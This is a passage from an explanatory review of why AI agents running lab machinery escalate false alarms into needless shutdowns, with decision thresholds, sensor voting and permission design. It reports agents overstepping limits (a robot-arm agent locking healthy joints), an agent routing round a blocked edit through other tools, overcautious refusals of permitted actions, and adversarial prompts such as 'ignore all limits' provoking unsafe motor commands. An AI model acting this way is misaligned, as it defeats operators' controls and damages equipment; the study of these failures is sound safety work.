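Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in more realistic tasks by reading annotated records of failed agent runs. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (a household game played in text). They classified the failures by hand and acknowledge that deciding whether a step was correct is subjective.

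Newer experiments support part of this account. *Pigeonholing* (2026) gave seven open-weight models science questions along with earlier wrong answers. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated mistakes already in the context. The models also became more confident after seeing answers in the context, even incorrect ones. An agent that has twice written "gear damage" might, by the same process, write it a third time with less doubt, although no one tested this on machinery diagnosis.

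Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied agents just after a tool call failed. Among four possible next actions, the probability of choosing the failed call again rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. When a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message, 83% of the increase remained. The models copied the failed call mainly because its text was present, not because they misunderstood the error. The six models had no more than 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. The result is a better explanation for agents that keep sending a bad request than for agents that shut a machine down.

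Such loops can also occur when a model manipulates objects. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a model tried to solve a mechanical puzzle, and its success rate was lower in conditions where it looped more (a correlation of −0.69). The model looped less when its observations contained random errors, perhaps because they broke up the pattern. The loops consisted of repeated moves and didn't include disabling equipment.

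A past mistake doesn't always make things worse. According to *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error without help also recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but from only 47.5% of errors of a different type. Part of that gap may exist because some types of error are easier to fix. In a more controlled experiment, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, 2026) stopped agents partway through planning tasks, after a wrong value had gone into the saved plan, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. The models got 66% of the remaining items right when given a truthful note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value, compared with 51% when given a note that contained no information.

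Self-conditioning seems to depend on whether anything in the context marks the mistake as a mistake. Nothing in the arm agent's context marked its claim about fractures as wrong, so self-conditioning is reasonable to suspect there, but the published run isn't enough to separate its effect from the summary's.

### Conclusions that outlast their evidence

A rolling summary can produce the five-message error even if the model reasons correctly at every check. Suppose the agent finds the heating-block alarm at the first check and records an 8.3% chance of a serious fault, but not that the alarm was the reason for it. At the second check, it reads "8.3%" and finds the same alarm. It treats the alarm as new evidence and correctly calculates 45%. If it records only the probability each time, it reaches 99.8% at the fifth check, which would take 20 minutes at the interval used on the arm.

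Agents usually express uncertainty in words rather than percentages, and those words can get lost from one summary to the next. An agent may write "possible gear damage", shorten it to "gear damage" in the next summary, and in the one after that treat the damage as a known fact that could lead to something worse. Nothing in its context then shows that the damage was originally a guess.

Simeon and colleagues give much the same explanation for the robot arm. Nothing in the system ever discarded a conclusion, so they regard steady tightening as the natural result of the design. The model did receive the camera picture, but it carried no more authority than the accumulated notes. At each check the agent received only its summary and two camera frames, so it couldn't go back through the night's pictures to see whether anything had changed.

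The best experimental support comes from *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which planted an answer to the wrong question in an agent's memory, for 190 questions and four memory systems. One version of the agent stored the answer once, another retrieved it six times, and a third also saved a reworded copy after each retrieval. Retrieval alone barely changed the planted answer's share of later search results, but saving copies increased it sharply in all four systems.

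Li and colleagues then added a verified correction, but the copies continued to compete with it. Their share of the results stayed high through 30 further searches, even though the agent saved nothing during them. These memories held many separate records, whereas the arm's agent kept rewriting one summary. In both systems, an agent's earlier output could return as if it were information about the world.

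A model's own notes may also influence it unusually strongly. Kawada and Kellis found that a suggested answer persuades a model more if the model already considered that answer likely, and an agent's notes will often contain such answers. How a note describes its source could matter too. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), a user's remark that a tool had returned an answer influenced most models nearly as much as the tool's own result. By inference, a line such as "load readings indicate a sheared gear" might influence an agent controlling machinery nearly as much as an actual reading, even if the agent had misinterpreted the load.

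This cause has better support from physical equipment than the other five, but that support is still the one unrepeated run on the arm.

### Distracting and alarming text

Much of an agent's context may be irrelevant to the current reading, such as old logs or warnings about parts that are working normally. *Aegis* (2025) examined failures in which an agent had the information it needed but used it wrongly. With GPT-4.1, these made up 88% of failures in simulated retail work, 75% in airline bookings, 60% in file handling and 33% in customer records. Some involved operations as simple as a comparison, which *Aegis* attributes to distraction by surrounding text rather than an inability to compare.

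The equivalent failure in machine control might be an agent that reads 58 °C, has a limit of 70 °C in its instructions, and still reports overheating because the rest of the text in its context is about overheating. GPT-4.1 is an old model, so its share of such failures is weak evidence about current models. The decline that Sinha and colleagues measured with an error-free history supports the same conclusion, but it was mostly absent in the large 2025 models.

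A separate claim is that frightening language makes a model's own reports more fearful. The recorded cases fit this claim, since the arm's instructions mentioned heat in advance and the vending agents' language grew more urgent as they wrote to one another. A proper test would hold the readings fixed and change only the wording, perhaps from "error 17" to "critical failure". None of the experiments described here did that, so the effect of tone is still a guess.

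Agents differ in how they react to errors, and some barely respond to error text. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) tested models trained to play ALFWorld. After an action had succeeded, the researchers replaced the normal feedback with "Nothing happens." All but one of the agents still took the same next action nearly every time. One agent solved 91.8% of new games normally and 74.6% with every observation blank, so it was often following a routine that didn't depend on what it observed. An agent like that would be more likely to miss a necessary stop than to make a needless one.

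### Not knowing what is normal for the machine

The 8.3% in the heating-block example depends on how often a healthy block gives the message. If healthy blocks give it in half of checks, one message means a 1.8% chance of a serious fault. If they give it once in a thousand checks, the chance is 90%. The message text is the same in both cases. An experienced technician has some sense of these rates for a particular machine, but a newly connected agent does not unless someone supplies them.

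The meaning of a motor temperature reading can depend on the particular robot. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a walking robot whose knee motors repeatedly gave overheating warnings. The researchers loaded the robot until its joints stalled and recorded the temperatures for an hour. The lighter version reached its 72 °C cutoff and shut down after about 30 minutes. The other version used different motors with an 80 °C limit, so a reading of 75 °C would be within its limit but above the lighter version's cutoff. Heat sinks worked well on the second version but hardly at all on the first, probably because its motors had plastic housings. The researchers learned this from an hour of measurements, and rereading the warning would not have revealed it.

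The arm's elbow is another example. SO-ARM arms use Feetech servos, and *Nori A3* (2026), a paper on a low-cost two-armed robot, describes how that class of servo usually fails. When the joint can't reach a commanded position, the control program pushes harder, the stalled motor draws a large current, and the heat eventually damages the motor. *Nori A3* describes this failure as thermal at every stage, not mechanical. An agent that knew this would have had good reason to worry about a hot elbow and less reason to suspect sheared gears. *Nori A3* also reports finding no other published low-cost robot with documented protection against this failure, so a model may have had little to learn from.

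Even if an agent knows what is normal, it may give that knowledge too little weight. Kawada and Kellis compared models with an ideal reasoner that combines its earlier beliefs with new evidence. On arithmetic questions, the nine models they measured gave their earlier beliefs between 0.20 and 0.65 of the proper weight, and less when the new value came from a tool than when it came from a user. If a model discounted the heating block's 1% fault rate to the same degree, then after one message it would put the chance of a fault between 31% and 78%, when the correct figure is 8.3%. This range is only an illustration, because the weights were measured on arithmetic questions rather than fault rates.

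Neither robot paper tested a language model's diagnosis. The argument from missing knowledge makes sense from an engineering standpoint, but no one has shown how much of a real escalation missing knowledge explains.

### Training that favours caution or action

Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that people or other programs rate highly. If raters prefer a cautious answer whenever fire is mentioned, a model could learn to treat shutdown as the safe choice. If they prefer visible effort, it could learn to change something at every check, even when it would do better to report that nothing new has happened. Both ideas are conjecture, since none of the studies here traces a needless shutdown to the model's training.

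A few observations are compatible with a bias towards caution. At QuEra, Claude paused for confirmation before slightly risky actions, and some agents in *Aegis* wrongly concluded that permitted actions, such as upgrading an eligible airline ticket, were forbidden. But Claude responded to foam at Genentech by trying again, which was neither cautious nor helpful.

Another, simpler explanation for visible action on the robot arm is that the daemon sent 19 repair requests while the elbow was hot, and an agent that receives such a request tends to change something, whatever its training. Simeon and colleagues consider the direction of the drift a matter of luck, which also counts against the idea that agents have a fixed preference for shutting things down.

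### Are weak models or poor harnesses to blame?

These failures may reflect outdated models and careless software, and quite a lot of evidence supports that view. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol counted repeated reports almost perfectly, and reasoning protected the Qwen3 models from their own earlier errors. The docking robot's breakdown did not recur in newer models, and the arm's model may have been a cheap one that others have since surpassed. A strong 2026 model can understand that five copies of a message are one piece of evidence.

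A model that understands the error in a puzzle may still make it when controlling machinery. Kawada and Kellis asked models to judge suggested answers and then, separately, to solve the same problems with those suggestions present. On logic problems, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the suggestions they had correctly rejected. The twelve models included members of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, so the figure may not hold for the strongest commercial models. The results also suggest that a false message can reduce a stronger model's accuracy more, because that model was more likely to be right without it.

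The most relevant test of capable 2026 models is a second experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues. They stopped agents just after a change to a database in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They then separately controlled whether the database contained the change and whether the agent's record showed success or failure. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 took over and tried to finish the task.

| True state of the database | Tasks completed after a success message | Tasks completed after a failure message |
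|---|---|---|
| Change present | 49% | 38% |
| Change absent | 28% | 45% |

A single false error message thus raised the share of unfinished tasks by 11 percentage points, and a single false success message raised it by 17. The models could have looked at the database and ignored the record, but evidently they often didn't. The experiment tested eight models from four companies. By the researchers' stricter standard, six of them clearly benefited more or less from a success message depending on whether it was true. The experiment measured unfinished tasks, not shutdowns, and the true and false messages also differed in detail. But it shows that models well beyond the 2025 generation can still act on a wrong status report without checking it.

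The harness supplied both the false report and the summary on the robot arm, as a sceptic could fairly point out. But "poor harness" describes how several of these causes operate more than it offers a rival explanation. A better model can count copies correctly if it knows they are copies, but it cannot recover the origin of an alarm when its summary left that out, or the normal temperature of a motor that nobody measured.

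The choice of model still matters, and price is a weak reason to use a poor one for occasional checks. In the tests by Shao and colleagues, 14,400 short questions cost $80.06 with Opus 5.5 and $1.26 with Haiku 5.5, at the discounted rate for requests that can wait. At those rates, one question every five minutes would cost about $1.60 a day with Opus and under 3 cents with Haiku. Real checks would cost more because they include logs and pictures and need prompt answers, which rules out the discount. Even so, the difference is small compared with the cost of an expensive machine sitting disabled overnight.

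## Deciding when an error should stop the machine

If a heating block has an 8.3% chance of a serious fault, whether to switch it off depends on both that chance and how bad it would be to shut down a working block or keep running a faulty one. The rule for combining these is ordinary decision arithmetic, but none of the recorded cases tests it on an agent that controls equipment.

### A threshold from two costs

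Let *S* be the cost of a needless stop and *M* the extra cost of a missed one, meaning the damage that a timely stop would have prevented. If the chance of a serious fault is *p*, stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *S*, because it wastes *S* whenever there is no fault. Running on has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Stopping is cheaper when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *S*, which rearranges to:

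*p* > *S* / (*S* + *M*)

Suppose a needless stop would spoil samples worth $20,000, while a missed stop would allow $100,000 of avoidable damage. The agent should then stop if the chance that a stop is needed exceeds 20,000 / 120,000, or 16.7%. At 8.3%, the expected cost is about $8,300 for running on and $18,300 for stopping, so the agent should keep the block running and get another reading. After five independent alarms, the chance is 99.8% and the expected cost is $99,800 for running on and only $40 for stopping, so the agent should stop.

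The same five error lines in a log can justify stopping the machine or, if one stuck flag produced them all, only taking another reading.

A second, independent sensor can usually settle whether to stop the machine. Of the 108 blocks that gave an alarm in the earlier example, 9 were faulty and 99 healthy. A second sensor with the same error rates would also give an alarm for 8.1 of the faulty blocks and 9.9 of the healthy ones, on average. If it does, the chance of a fault rises to 8.1 in 18, or 45%, well above the threshold. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 0.9 in 90, or 1%.

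Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so rough estimates are often enough. Doubling *M* lowers the threshold to 9.1% and halving it raises the threshold to 28.6%, but 8.3% is below both. People who know the equipment should supply the costs, because an agent can't tell from a temperature reading what the samples are worth.

The agent also needs enough time to take the second reading. If the block is warming by 2 °C a minute from 37 °C, it will reach 60 °C, the temperature at which its fuse blows, in less than 12 minutes. An agent that checks every five minutes would get only two more readings before then.

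### Spurious trips and voting sensors

Engineers in the process industries, such as oil and chemicals, call a needless stop a spurious trip. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) defines it as the activation of a safety function when nothing required it. A safety function consists of sensors, a logic unit and devices such as shutdown valves that together put the process into a safe state. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* (Lundteigen and Rausand) quotes a broader definition, any "non-intended process shutdown", which would include one ordered by an agent.

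The international standard IEC 61511 requires designers to state the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips for each safety function. According to Ye, engineers often ignore this requirement because the standards count spurious trips as "safe failures". Yet frequent trips can make a plant less safe, because operators lose trust in the function and may bypass it, and every restart is another chance for human error. *S* therefore includes these safety risks as well as lost production.

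Plants can reduce spurious trips by letting several sensors vote. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018) describes the choice of arrangement as a balance between the required level of safety and the rate and consequences of spurious trips. Under two-out-of-three voting, the machine stops only if at least two of three sensors raise the alarm. Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm in 1% of checks (*p* = 0.01, where *p* now means the false-alarm rate), independently of the others. Exactly two sensors give a false alarm with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and all three do so with probability *p*³. The chance of a false stop is then:

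3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 0.000297 + 0.000001 = 0.000298

That is about one check in 3,400, compared with one in 100 for a single sensor. If each sensor also misses 1% of real faults, the common arrangements compare as follows.

| Rule for stopping | False stops when healthy | Real faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor raises an alarm | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors does | 1.99% | 0.01% |
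| Both of two sensors do | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| At least two of three sensors do | 0.03% | 0.03% |

A plant with two sensors can reduce needless shutdowns only by missing more real hazards, or the reverse. With a third sensor, it can reduce both by shutting down when at least two of the three detect a hazard. *What Is the Real Risk Reduction for 3 Sensors Using the Mid-Value* (2021), a chemical-engineering conference poster, calls the move to this two-out-of-three voting a good idea, but adds that some plants, without much analysis, also used the same three sensors to control the process. A fault common to the sensors could then upset the process and prevent the safety system from detecting the upset.

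Engineers call the share of failures that affect all the voting devices at once the beta factor (β). ABB's *Functional Safety Jargon Buster* (2018) gives the example of heat disabling three flow sensors in the same area. In Ye's formula, the rate of spurious trips under two-out-of-three voting is 6(1 − β)²λ²*D* + βλ, where λ is the rate for one sensor and *D* is the average repair time.

Suppose each sensor trips falsely once in ten years and takes a day to repair. If the sensors shared no causes of failure, the group would trip falsely about once in 6,000 years. With a beta factor of 10%, the group would trip falsely about once a century, almost always from a shared cause.

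### Why three model calls are not three votes

Asking a language model three times whether to stop and following the majority does not protect against errors in a log that all three calls read. If a stuck flag puts a false alarm in the log, every call receives it. In the example above, the chance of a false stop would return to 1%, even if the model reasoned perfectly about what it read.

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) proves that when three voters are each right more than half the time, their majority becomes less accurate as their errors become more correlated, until it is no better than a single voter. Three models from different companies came close to that limit when they predicted stocks, and together were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was correct 59.9% of the time, compared with an expected 64.9% for independent voters with the same accuracy.

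Repeated calls to the same model also share its mistakes. In a test on legal documents, *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) took majority votes over three identical requests. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 83.33% both with and without voting, and Claude Sonnet 5 rose only from 82.50% to 82.91%. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried using a different reasoning strategy for each attempt at a competition mathematics problem to make the errors less alike, but that did not work either.

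Combining different models seems to help a little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for nine independent voters of similar accuracy.

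Researchers disagree about how much the choice of models affects whether they make the same errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 model set-ups to check product labels, measured an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that mixing families did not reduce shared errors, and its ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent votes, even when unanimous. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors, so using better models may not reduce the overlap.

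All these experiments used text or market data, so their exact figures may not apply to machinery. Voting can still help, since the panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members. For a heating block, though, a second thermometer is likely to help more than a second model, because it can show that the log is wrong.

### Responses between running on and switching off

An agent that isn't sure about an error usually has more than two choices. For the heating block, they might be these.

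| Response | Action | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Request the temperature again | The first request may have got lost |
| Check | Read a separate thermometer | The alarm may be false or stuck |
| Slow down | Lower the limit on heater power | The block is too warm but warming slowly |
| Hold | Keep the samples at 37 °C and accept no new ones | The cause is unclear and the temperature is steady |
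| Hand over | Send a technician the readings | The cause may be physical, or the next step is costly |
| Switch off | Cut the heater's power | The chance of a fault is above the threshold, and off is safe |

These are engineering suggestions, and an agent can combine them, for example by holding the block at 37 °C while it reads the second thermometer. Retrying is safest for readings, because a repeated command may carry out an action twice. A reduced limit should come with a condition for restoring it, such as ten minutes below 45 °C. Otherwise, the agent may keep tightening the limit, as the robot-arm agent did. A handover needs a time limit and a fallback in case nobody answers. Who may order the final shutdown is a separate question of permissions.

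Whether switching off is safe depends on the equipment. A simple heater is usually safest when off, but a freezer usually needs to stay on. According to Fortune's *College files $1 million lawsuit over allegations a cleaner turned off a lab freezer* (2023), a cleaner at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute heard a freezer's alarm and tried to turn its circuit breakers on, but turned them off by mistake. The freezer warmed from −80 °C to −32 °C, and the institute says it lost more than 20 years of research. A notice on the door said the freezer was beeping because it was under repair and asked people not to unplug it.

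The case shows how large *S* can be, but it isn't evidence about how agents reason, because the cleaner was trying to keep the freezer on. For most freezer faults *M* is close to zero, because switching off a freezer that can't stay cold doesn't save its contents. This puts the threshold *S* / (*S* + *M*) close to 100%. The agent should call someone or arrange to move the samples, and leave electrical faults to the circuit breaker.

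The safe state for a batch can change from one step to the next. A robot can wait if it hasn't mixed the ingredients yet, but cutting the heat or the stirring halfway through a heated reaction might ruin the product or leave an unstable mixture. The best choice may then be to finish the batch and not start another, or to move it to a stable holding condition, like the 4 °C hold used after the DNA-copying reaction. The process's designers should specify a safe state for each step, because an agent may not be able to work one out during a fault.

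### A justified halt after four failures

*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stopped for a good reason. The agent sets up and supervises series of experiments in which a statistical program uses the results so far to choose the next trial. One series searched 1,512 molecules for the smallest gap between two excited energy states. Every trial was a computer calculation, so the halt is not evidence about stopping laboratory equipment.

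Late in the campaign, four trials in a row failed in the same part of the calculation. After the third, the agent noted the repeated failure and adopted a stopping rule. When the fourth failed, it created a stop marker for the program that ran the trials. The program halted before requesting more molecules, saved its records and paused the campaign so it could resume later.

The fault was a missing graphics processor. The agent discovered this only later, when the operator asked for a simple calculation on water and the same error appeared. The software for using a graphics processor was installed, but the computer had none available, and the program crashed instead of switching to the ordinary processor. The agent corrected the code, and the water calculation then worked.

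The halt was justified even before anyone knew the cause. Only one of the campaign's other 40 trials failed, by exceeding a time limit. If failures occurred independently at that rate, the chance of four in a row would be about 1 in 2.6 million, so a shared cause was far more likely. Each failure also came from a new attempt rather than from rereading one stuck alarm. The next trial would probably have failed too, and a needless pause would have wasted little but time. By the same arithmetic, the agent could reasonably have stopped after three failures.

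The agent's response was also proportionate to what it knew. It inferred that something was repeatedly breaking the calculations and paused them, but it did not declare the computer damaged or lock it permanently.

### Harder decisions on a chemistry robot

The same agent supervised RoboChem-Flex, a robot that pumps chemicals through a lit reactor and measures how much product they form. The first experiment gave a yield of exactly zero, which could have meant a failed reaction or a failed measurement. At the operator's request, the agent examined the raw data and found that the instrument had run correctly but detected no product. The campaign continued while the agent checked.

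Later, the robot's analysis software rejected a result because the signal from the product was too broad. The program paused the campaign, and the operator told the agent to repeat the experiment, which gave a yield of 48.5%. Under another set of conditions, two results failed the same check, and the agent advised against a third attempt. The operator asked for one anyway, and it passed with a yield of 45.1%. The operator then allowed up to three retries for failures of this kind.

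Next, the analysis crashed and returned no result. The program stopped without retrying, and the agent recommended inspecting the logs before a retry. The operator told it to treat the crash as another random measurement failure and retry. The retry gave 54.5%, but three of the next four results were zero, and then a run failed as the robot was shutting down. A technician later told the operator to discard all data from the crash onwards. The agent had been too cautious about the broad signals, but was probably right to want an inspection after the crash.

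These results also exposed a weakness in the stopping rule. The program would halt the campaign after five consecutive zero yields, but the results after the retry were 0%, 0%, 45.8% and 0%, so the one good result reset the count. A rule that allowed no more than two zeros in any five experiments would have stopped the campaign before the robot failed. However, this rule is proposed in hindsight and would need testing on ordinary runs to see how often it stopped them needlessly.

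In a separate campaign, the goal was a liquid mixture whose droplets had a contact angle (the angle at which a droplet's edge meets the surface) of 65°. The program recorded every failed measurement as 180°, a very bad result. A slightly shifted light had caused two of the failures, and the false values steered the search away from promising mixtures. After reviewing the results, the agent proposed retrying a failed measurement up to twice and leaving it blank if it still failed. An agent that monitors a heater should likewise treat "no reading" as unknown, because recording it as "too hot" would raise the estimated chance of a fault without evidence.

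### Should an agent always stop when unsure?

There is a reasonable case for always stopping. The rule is simple, it doesn't rely on a model to estimate probabilities, and people can usually undo the mistakes it leads to. QuEra's team preferred an overly cautious agent for similar reasons. But with the heating-block figures, the rule would be expensive. The table compares three policies over 1,000 checks, 108 of which produce an alarm. It leaves out the one fault that gives no alarm and assumes the second reading is free.

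| Policy after an alarm | Needless stops | Missed stops | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 99 | 0 | $1,980,000 |
| Never stop | 0 | 9 | $900,000 |
| Stop if a second sensor agrees | 9.9 | 0.9 | $288,000 |

With these costs, stopping at every alarm is the worst policy, worse than ignoring every alarm. But if a missed stop cost $10 million, the threshold for stopping would fall to 0.2%. Even a reassuring second reading would leave a 1% chance of a fault, so stopping at every alarm would be right. The argument for caution is therefore strong where a missed stop could injure someone or destroy a building.

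But a hazard that serious needs an interlock, whatever the agent decides. Once a thermal fuse protects against fire, *M* includes only the damage the fuse would not prevent, so the threshold rises. Constant stops could even weaken that protection if frustrated staff bypassed the safety equipment along with the agent's alarms, as Ye warns operators may do after frequent spurious trips.

"Always pause when unsure" is easier to defend, provided that pausing is safe. Suppose a robot can wait between experiments at a cost of $500 an hour, and a pause would prevent the same $100,000 of damage. A one-hour pause is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 0.5%, so an 8.3% chance easily justifies it. But the cost grows until someone answers, and a pause expected to last more than about 18 hours would no longer be worthwhile. QuEra's experiments waited overnight for confirmation, so someone has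 to be available to answer if the cost of pausing is to stay low.

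## Limiting which commands the agent may issue

A stopping threshold helps only if the agent applies it. Permissions can limit the damage when it doesn't, because software blocks a forbidden command whatever reason the agent gives. Several laboratories have described how they restrict their agents, and one team compared rules written in a prompt with rules enforced by code. None of them tested whether permissions prevent needless stops, so the case that they do rests on engineering reasoning.

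### Sorting commands by consequence

The procedure starts with a list of every command the agent's tools can send. People who know the machine then class each command by what harm it could do and how hard that harm would be to reverse. *APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses four such classes for an agent that processes X-ray data and can move motors at the Advanced Photon Source. Answering a question about physics does no harm. Processing an image badly wastes computing time, but the agent can process it again. Moving a motor to the wrong position can lose minutes or hours of beam time, and driving it past its limit can break equipment.

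Each command then gets one of four permissions: free use, use within fixed limits, use after a person confirms, or no access. The permissions for the heating block might look like this.

| Command | Worst likely result | Reversing it | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the temperature | None | Nothing to reverse | Free |
| Hold at 37 °C and accept no new samples | Lost time | Seconds | Free, with a message to staff |
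| Change the target temperature | Spoiled samples | Easy if someone notices early | Only between 35 and 39 °C |
| Switch off the heater | Spoiled samples | Impossible once they spoil | Confirmation, except in a defined emergency |
| Disable the heater until someone resets it | Spoiled samples and an idle machine | Needs a technician | Confirmation |
| Change the temperature at which the alarm sounds | A hidden fault or constant false alarms | Easy, but people may not notice the change | No access |

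Any command not on the list should be off limits, so that one nobody thought about doesn't become available by accident. The harness can also dry-run a new command for its first week, recording what it would have sent without sending anything.

Even commands meant only to read data can have physical effects. Some devices clear an alarm once software has read it, and the robot in *Butter-Bench* went over the edge of some stairs while positioning itself to take a photo. The list of allowed commands should also include waiting. *EAA* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs microscopy experiments at the Advanced Photon Source. If the agent sends a message without a tool call, the harness can tell it to make one or end the task. This stops the agent from giving up early, but an agent watching a machine needs a tool for "check again in five minutes", or the harness may cause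 it to change something when it should wait.

Whether a command should be allowed also depends on what the machine is doing, since switching off an empty heating block does no harm. Möller and colleagues account for this in RoBridge, the program that connects their agent to the RoboChem-Flex chemistry robot. RoBridge divides the robot's operation into nine phases and checks each request against the current phase before anything reaches the hardware. If the request doesn't fit, the agent gets a message naming the phase and the action that would change it. RoBridge also rejects reaction conditions that the robot's current configuration doesn't support. It allows only one campaign at a time, but the agent can queue many experiments within it.

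In RoBridge, the agent can't start the chemistry until a technician has certified that the right vials are in the right places. The technician does this in a dialog box on the robot's own computer, which the agent can't reach over the network. Möller and colleagues required this step because a remote agent can't check whether a vial is full. RoBridge also logs every change of phase in a chain of entries that makes later tampering detectable.

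### Why the right to stop needs its own rule

Giving an agent unlimited permission to shut things down can cause problems, as the robot-arm case shows, even though stopping seems cautious. Requiring confirmation for every stop is also risky, because an agent that detects liquid running towards an electrical socket can't wait ten minutes for an answer, as it could before changing a target temperature.

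A single "stop" permission can't handle both situations, so the tools should offer separate commands. A hold suspends the work while the sensors stay on, and the agent can end the hold. A shutdown puts the machine into its safe state. Disabling a part keeps it out of service until someone restores it. Adjusting a protective limit changes when an alarm or cutoff will trigger.

Lightfall, a control platform from Pandolfi and colleagues, makes part of this distinction. It has separate controls for pausing, resuming and aborting a scan. Only a session with a staff login can abort a scan, and the agent needs a further confirmation before it aborts and resets.

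Tightening a limit can be as harmful as loosening it. Lowering the heating block's cutoff from 60 °C to 38 °C would cause needless stops, and raising it to 90 °C would prevent necessary ones. The agent should therefore not be able to change protective limits. It could still lower an operating limit temporarily, for example by capping the heater at half power for 30 minutes, after which the old value returns automatically.

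Under these rules, the robot-arm agent could have reduced the elbow's torque and moved the arm to a resting position. It would have needed a person's approval to zero the three joints, and nobody was there to give it. It could not have used the permanent lock. By morning the agent might still have treated the fractures as real, but the arm would probably have been usable. This is only an inference from the design, because nobody has rerun the case with such permissions.

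The agent controlling that arm also wrote and repaired its own tools, so it could have rewritten any permission stored inside them. Limits have to be stored where the agent can't edit them.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

APEXA's limits are in the server that sends commands to the motors. Before each move, ordinary code checks the limit switches, the permitted range, the speed and the length of any continuous movement. It also blocks any single move that covers more than half of the motor's travel.

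Tripathi and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios intended to provoke unsafe commands, including requests for impossible positions, requests for contradictory movements, and instructions to ignore all limits and move to 999. They ran every scenario on a simulated motor controller with four models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and smaller GPT-5-mini.

| Where the safety rules were | Dangerous commands in 200 trials |
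|---|---|
| Only in the prompt, in about 700 tokens (pieces of text) | 15 |
| In the checking code | 0 |

Of the 15 dangerous commands, nine were single moves that were too large, four had targets outside the permitted range, one followed an injected instruction, and one moved several axes together without protection. Every model failed at least once.

The zero failures confirm that the checks handled 50 cases correctly, but they don't estimate how often the checks would fail on cases nobody wrote down. The code blocks a forbidden command no matter which model sends it, so Tripathi and colleagues can reproduce the result without running a model. The 15 failures are better evidence about the models, which broke the rules in 7.5% of trials designed to elicit violations, even though the rules were in their prompts. The researchers ran the prompt-only version once, so another run might give a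 somewhat different figure.

Like Carnegie Mellon's fault tests, this test can't detect excessive caution, because refusal was the right answer in every scenario. The five checks concern movement, so they would not necessarily stop an agent from disabling a healthy motor. A team worried about needless stops would have to add a sixth check for that.

Fixed limits can also catch a person's mistake. In Möller and colleagues' contact-angle campaign, the operator told the agent to search mixtures with up to 60% ethanol, forgetting that the equipment could guarantee only 50%. When the agent's program requested 60%, the equipment rejected the request. A rule in the prompt would not have helped, because the operator had put the wrong limit there.

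The permission system worked, but the program recorded the refused request as 180°, as it did with failed measurements, and so created false evidence about the chemistry. The next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol, although the best mixture of the whole campaign later turned out to contain 50%.

The same could happen with machinery. EAA's tools check that values such as motor positions are in range and return an error if they aren't, so that the agent can correct its request. But an agent that keeps sending the same bad request will fill its log with errors from a machine that is working normally. A refusal should therefore be worded so that the agent doesn't mistake it for a fault. For example, "Refused: 42 °C is above the 39 °C limit; nothing changed and the heater is working" is much safer than "command failed".

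A hard limit suits a move that could break a motor, but a warning is enough when the agent takes harmless steps in an unusual order. EAA has a set order of steps for focusing a microscope, and if the agent departs from it, EAA gives a warning but doesn't stop the agent. In one demonstration, the agent sensibly repeated a scan out of order because the first scan had shown no clear peak.

### Closing the other routes to a command

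An agent that can't use one tool may find another with the same effect. In a session that Pandolfi and colleagues describe, the agent tried to rename a label on a control panel and a guard blocked the edit. It then tried to overwrite the whole panel file with a different tool, and after that to run Python code. The agent asked the user what to do only after guards had blocked those attempts too. The label was harmless, and the agent may have treated the first refusal as an ordinary software problem. But if the guard had blocked a command to disable a motor, the agent could have used an unguarded Python tool to disable it anyway.

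Programming tools therefore need stricter rules than their names suggest. By default, EAA asks a person to approve each call to its Python or command-line tools. It can also run them in a container, an environment that limits the files they can change and their network access.

The Model Hardware Standard lets agents control a device through MCP, typed commands or code files. All three use the standard's driver, so the driver is a sensible place for limits. Users attach plain-language notes to the driver about things the code doesn't reveal, such as a robot arm's weight. The driver turns these into a reference file listing what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits will apply. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives a robot arm's speed and angles as examples of what the standard can limit.

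Limiting commands matters more when the agent writes scripts. Anthropic describes Claude experimenting with a laser while watching the beam through a camera, then writing a script that aligned the laser with a single command. Such a script runs faster and more predictably than a model choosing each step. But a person who approves the script sees only one request, and the script may send hundreds of commands, so the driver has to check each one.

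The notes depend on what the user remembers. Whether the user writes them alone or answers an agent's questions, a forgotten limit will probably be missing from the reference file. The ethanol limit was the kind of detail that people forget. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's grasp of physical situations still requires expert oversight, and is developing further safety evaluations with its partners before it makes the standard public.

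### When an approved command never runs

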